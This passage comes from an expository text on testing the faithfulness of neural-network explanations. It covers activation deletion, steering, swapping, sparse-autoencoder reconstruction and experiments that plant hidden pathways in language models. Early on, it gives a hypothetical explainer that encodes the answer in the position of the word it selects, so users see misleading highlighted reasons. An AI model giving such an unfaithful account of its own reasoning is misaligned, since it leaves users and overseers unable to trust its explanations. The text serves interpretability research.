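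One example from Madsen and colleagues addresses a problem with deletion tests, which give a model inputs unlike any it was trained on. If the training data includes many texts with words removed, such inputs are no longer unusual. An evaluator can then delete the supposedly important words and observe the deployed model directly, instead of retraining a separate one. They cite successful uses of this approach with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two older language models, without restricting the models' design.

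Another approach trains the predictor together with an explainer, which selects a few words from the input and passes only those to the predictor. Joint training can lead the explainer to encode the answer in its choice of words, which makes the explanation misleading even though the predictor receives nothing else. For example, the explainer might classify a review itself, then select the first word if the review is positive and the last word if it is negative. The predictor could then get every answer right from the word's position alone, and a user might see "The" highlighted as the reason for a good rating. Training the explainer separately can prevent this, though its explanations may still be wrong for unusual inputs.

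Madsen and colleagues also consider language models that explain their own answers. They regard this as the riskiest option, because such models learn from explanations that people wrote, and people don't know how the model reached its answer. The training therefore rewards convincing explanations whether or not they are true.

All of these approaches have drawbacks. Training needs a measurable stand-in for faithfulness, and a model can improve on the stand-in without its explanations becoming more faithful. Concept-based versions also need labels or edited texts. For the restaurant reviews, people wrote more than 12,000 edited versions, and five workers labelled each text. Madsen and colleagues argue that the belief that models can become explainable without losing accuracy still needs support. The small changes in Laguna and colleagues' tests are encouraging, but they come from only a few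 tasks.

A changed model also needs new safety checks. A hospital that has tested an X-ray classifier on its own patients can't assume that the results apply to the fine-tuned version, even if the average accuracy is the same. Explanations of the new model also don't explain what the old one did. If a bank replaces its loan model with one built to be explainable, a customer whom the old model turned down still needs an explanation of the old model.

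## Interventions that alter activations while the model runs

Researchers can also test an explanation by changing a model's activations while it runs. This leaves the weights unchanged but puts the model in a state that it didn't produce by itself and might never reach on ordinary inputs.

Suppose the last step of a network computes

output = h₁ + 3·max(0, h₂ − 1)

and h₂ lies between 0 and 1 on every natural input. The second term is then always zero, so the output is simply h₁. If a researcher moves h₂ from 0.2 to 0.8, nothing happens. Moving it to 2 adds 3 to the output, through a path that no natural input uses. It is true that h₂ can change the output, but a researcher who concluded that the network relies on h₂ would be wrong.

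### Removing, adding and swapping

Deletion tests remove a concept by replacing the activations h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1. This sets the concept's score, v·h, to zero, but it can also activate the dormant path in the example. Suppose h is (2, 0.5) and v is (0.8, −0.6). The score is 1.3, so the new activations are (0.96, 1.28), and the output falls from 2 to 1.80. Without the dormant path, it would have fallen to 0.96. The researcher therefore sees only a small effect, even though the deletion removed more than half of h₁.

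A score of zero can be far from the scores the model normally produces. If scores are around 5 for inputs with the concept and 3 for inputs without it, setting them all to zero changes each score by about 5 or 3, whereas setting them all to 4 changes each by about 1.

Removing one direction can also leave traces of the concept elsewhere. Suppose the concept raises two neurons by 1 each, on average, and v covers only the second. A new probe can still detect the concept from the first. A logistic-regression probe cannot detect the concept once the average activations with and without it are equal. The erasure method LEACE is designed to make these averages equal using the linear edit with the smallest average squared change. This keeps the edited activations close to the originals, but a small change can still cross a threshold such as h₂ = 1. A nonlinear probe may also still detect the concept.

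Adding a direction, often called steering, replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction v may be a CAV or the difference between the average activations in two conditions. In the example, with v = (0, 1) and h₂ = 0.2, a strength of 0.6 has no effect and a strength of 1.8 adds 3. Strong steering is common. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

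Swapping looks safer because the new value comes from a real input. If p_A and p_B are the scores of inputs A and B along v, then copying from A into B gives

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Swapping h₂ alone can never activate the dormant path, because every natural value of h₂ is at most 1, but swapping along a direction that mixes the neurons can. Let B have activations (0, 0.9), A have (2, 0.9), and v be (0.6, 0.8). Their scores along v differ by 1.2, so the swap changes B's activations to (0.72, 1.86) and raises the output from 0 to 3.30. The output for A itself is only 2, so swapping this one component has a larger effect than replacing all of B's activations with A's.

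### Replacing activations with a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder encodes activations h as a long list of features, z = max(0, Eh + b), and decodes the list back into activations, ĥ = Dz + c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to keep ĥ close to h while leaving most entries of z at zero. A researcher can then set one feature to zero, such as the one for stripes, and pass the decoded activations to the next layer.

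But ĥ differs from h even if the researcher edits nothing. The difference, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, and its size relative to the variance of the activations is a common measure of quality. A small error can still matter. In the four-input example used earlier for CKA, deleting the concept removed only about 1% of the layer's variance.

To measure the cost to a language model, researchers run it with ĥ in place of h and see how much worse it predicts the next word. They often compare this with a run in which the layer's activations are all zero:

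loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 10 with the whole layer set to zero. The loss recovered is 6.8/7, or 97%, which is high mainly because setting the layer to zero does so much damage. The rise of 0.2 still means that the model gives the correct next word about 18% less probability than before, as a geometric average. The plain increase in loss is easier to interpret.

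One remedy is to add the reconstruction error e back after editing the features. The activations then stay exactly the same when no feature is edited, so any change in the output comes from the edit. But e contains whatever the autoencoder does not capture, so part of the computation bypasses the named features, much as the correction in a hybrid bottleneck model bypasses the concepts.

### How far common interventions stray

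Grant and colleagues asked whether such methods keep activations within the natural distribution. They first proved that swapping the values of single neurons between inputs can move activations outside it. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). One input has activations (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input gives (1, 1). This combination never occurs naturally, because it is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though each value is normal by itself. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

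They then measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One added the average difference in activations between two conditions, one replaced activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and one swapped coordinates found by Boundless DAS. Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many coordinates to swap. For the autoencoder, they compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with natural activations.

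Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. They add that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural distribution do no harm because they don't affect what later layers compute. If the next layer computes only h₁ + h₂, then adding (1, −1) to the activations doesn't change the result. More generally, adding v to the activations h is harmless to a step with weights W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh.

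In another of their examples, later layers respond only to the sign of a feature. Suppose the feature is 1 for small objects and 3 for large ones. Copying the 1 into a run with a large object creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change that cancels out in h₁ + h₂ doesn't affect a claim about the sum, but it could mislead someone studying what h₁ contributes.

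Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive ("hidden pathways") or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example is a network with three units, whose activations add up to a score. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural inputs. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to both class-B inputs.

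| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, with difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, with difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions change the answer from B to A. For the first input, the change goes through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. For the second, it goes through unit 1, which natural class-A inputs also use. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this difference and count both interventions as successes.

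As a check, Grant and colleagues moved the altered activations to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. The score for the first input then fell to zero, which they took as confirmation that the success depended on leaving the natural distribution. The check is weaker than it looks because an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. Here, the nearest average is the midpoint between the two natural class-A inputs, and the network doesn't assign that midpoint to class A.

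To illustrate a delayed effect, Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. After the intervention on the first class-B input, the network answers A while the context signal is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1 it answers C, although a signal of that strength never produces C on natural inputs. A researcher who tested the intervention only with a weak context signal would miss this effect. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts, though nobody can test them all, and reporting any departure that affects later layers.

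### Training swaps to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem with an extra training loss for DAS, which normally learns from the model's output alone. Suppose a swap should turn the representation of a red circle into that of a red square. They average the activations of natural red squares and use the result, h_CL, as a target for the swapped activations ĥ:

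L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

This is the counterfactual latent loss (L_CL). The total loss is εL_CL plus the usual DAS loss, so ε sets how strongly training pulls the swapped activations towards the target. In the experiment with Boundless DAS, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate.

They also tested a version that applies the loss only to the directions that carry the variables and works without the usual DAS loss. They used artificial activations with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise, which a small network sorted into ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two features fell from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007 with the new one. Swaps gave the intended answer more than 99% of the time with either loss, so this difference didn't show up in accuracy.

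The difference mattered more when the directions were learned on one group of classes and tested on another, where the new loss gave more accurate swaps than the usual one. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The runs used three different combinations of losses, so something else about the losses may explain part of this relationship.

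Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The target is also flawed because it is an average of natural activations, and in their three-unit network such an average is classified wrongly.

### The dispute over dormant paths

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how swapping activations between two inputs can change the output through a path the model doesn't normally use. The swap combines a "disconnected" direction, which differs between the two inputs but is ignored by later layers, with a "dormant" direction, which could change the output but has the same value for both inputs. Swapping along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping along their sum can, because it carries the difference from the disconnected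 direction into the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x. Its activations are (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the third neuron normally carries the input to the output. Setting h₃ to 5 makes the network treat an input of 1 as if it were 5. Swapping in the value from an input of 5 along the sum of the first two neurons' directions instead gives activations (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two swaps therefore can't be told apart by their outputs, though only the first uses the network's normal route.

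They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model passes along a signal about the position of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in a block of layer 8 neurons that the earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

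Each swap was scored by how much it reduced the model's lead for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the original lead. At 100% the two names are level, and above that the wrong name is ahead.

| What they swapped | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Block of neurons: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Block of neurons: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
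| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying only the learned direction in the block removes almost half the lead, but copying the whole block, which includes that direction, removes none of it. Most of the effect also vanishes without the disconnected part of the direction, which shouldn't affect the model's output. Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common, because the block has 3,072 neurons and the next step reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later layers. They regard the direction in the residual stream as genuine.

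Several of the researchers who developed DAS co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which argues that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the copying network, the direction of h₃ is genuine, and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains.

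That calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of 0.45, but the swap formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the vector first makes the output 5 again. The combined disconnected and dormant direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. In GPT-2 the test separates the two cases, because the direction in the block loses over two thirds of its effect and the one in the residual stream loses about a tenth.

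In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object that the swap in the block changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that the share of the lead removed can mislead, because if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half the lead is gone but the model behaves as before. That is true of a tiny lead, but GPT-2's average lead corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so three parts with an effect this large could together change the answer.

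Wu and colleagues have a stronger case against another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may simply produce the answer it was trained to produce, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so the network's geometry will often give a useful direction a disconnected part. Their objection seems right for a claim about control, because the direction in the block does change the output. But it doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 normally sends the position signal through that block, because copying the entire block had no such effect.

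### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the comparison with a full copy as a general standard. Copying all the activations at one place involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on there. Yet learned directions often have a larger effect. On the CausalGym benchmark, the typical score for DAS, which learns such directions, is two to three times that of a full copy.

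They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the activations of two inputs differ by (1, 0), and the output rises at the same rate with either neuron. A full copy changes the output by 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because this leaves out a perpendicular part with an effect of −0.207. If the output instead depends only on the second neuron, the full copy has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this second case.

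The usual training loss for DAS keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it favours such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a direction trained this way on film reviews had three times the effect of a full copy just before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training loss, so that it rewarded matching the network's own effect instead of producing the largest one. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess effect.

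By this standard, even the genuine direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect. It removed 140.7% of the lead, while copying the whole residual stream removed 123.6%. The difference probably comes from how DAS found the direction, so a larger effect isn't stronger evidence that a direction carries the concept.

Copying activations in full can also give misleading results if it covers only some of the words in a sentence. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations at two words had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire sentence, because the run combined parts of two different inputs.

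### Planting hidden pathways in real models

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary language model succeed for the right reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each added unit computes max(0, s − b), where s measures the activations along some direction and b is slightly above the highest value of s on any test prompt. Like the unit max(0, h₂ − 1), it outputs zero on every test prompt, but an intervention can activate it.

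This gives a known answer for each intervention. The researchers run each one with the planted units on and again with them off. If the intervention produces the intended answer only with the units on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

The experiments tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" and "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In three of the four types of pathway, at least one neuron takes an unusual value. The fourth spreads the signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual, like the point (1, 1) outside the disc.

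Their detection test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, can be run without first locating the pathways. It records each later neuron's range of activation on natural prompts that produce the same answer. It then repeats the intervention while holding every such neuron within its range, and divides the resulting drop in the model's lead for that answer by a typical lead. If the limits reduce the lead from 4 to 1, and a typical lead is 3, the result is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. In the formula with h₂, the limits would hold max(0, h₂ − 1) at zero, which would remove the extra 3.

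A refined version first moves the later activations to the nearest point on a local approximation of the natural distribution, which should help with unusual combinations. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing successes through the wrong mechanism from genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance. "Distance" is the distance from the altered activations to the nearest natural example, and "visible" covers the three pathway types with unusual single neurons.

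| Task and model | Distance, visible | Range test, visible | Range test, combination only | Refined test, combination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He/she: GPT-2 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| He/she: Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| He/she: Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| He/she: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Is/are: GPT-2 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
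| Is/are: Pythia-1.4B | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Is/are: Pythia-6.9B | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Is/are: Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Using an intervention's distance from natural activations to judge whether its success is genuine is mostly no better than guessing, and often worse. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push is enough to set off a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This is a problem for attempts to make interventions safe just by keeping them small, including methods that choose the least disruptive replacement values and a recent method that uses a generative model of activations to move steered activations back towards natural ones.

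The range test's high scores call for some caution. For the planted units that are normally silent, holding each neuron within its natural range is almost the same as switching the units off, and the researchers determined the right answer by switching them off. The table also averages scores over separate experiments. When Liu and Chen instead pooled all the interventions for GPT-2 on the he/she task, the range test scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways. When they repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

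The test is least reliable when only the combination is unusual. The refined version helps on the three larger models, but on the he/she task it still performs close to chance for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Searches that find the hidden pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. On the he/she task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on the planted units when the pathway was visible. On the is/are task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS searches for whatever changes the output, so it will use a planted pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

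They then prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 largest principal components. With visible pathways in GPT-2, this restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of the he/she examples, and every success relied mainly on planted units. A researcher without the labels might have reported a second location for the concept.

Liu and Chen tested a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers, but only on GPT-2. On the he/she task with visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of the ordinary search's successes that relied mainly on planted units from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted units.

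Makelov and Wu disagreed partly about how often natural pathways cause problems, which planted pathways can't show. Liu and Chen therefore applied the range test to unmodified models, counting a success as suspicious if it lost more than a typical lead. For full copies, added differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. When they barred DAS from only the original direction and the largest component in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that models spread real information over many directions.

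Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the is/are task and 10 of its 71 on the he/she task were suspicious. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates, because an unmodified model has no known answer to check them against, and later layers may react to the restriction in ways that distort the result.

The test also covers only one kind of neuron at the last word of the prompt, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or other words. To find out what else it would miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. The test flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons took unusual values, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unusual. The low counts in unmodified models are therefore good evidence against visible pathways on these tasks, but hardly any evidence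 against pathways where only the combination is unusual.
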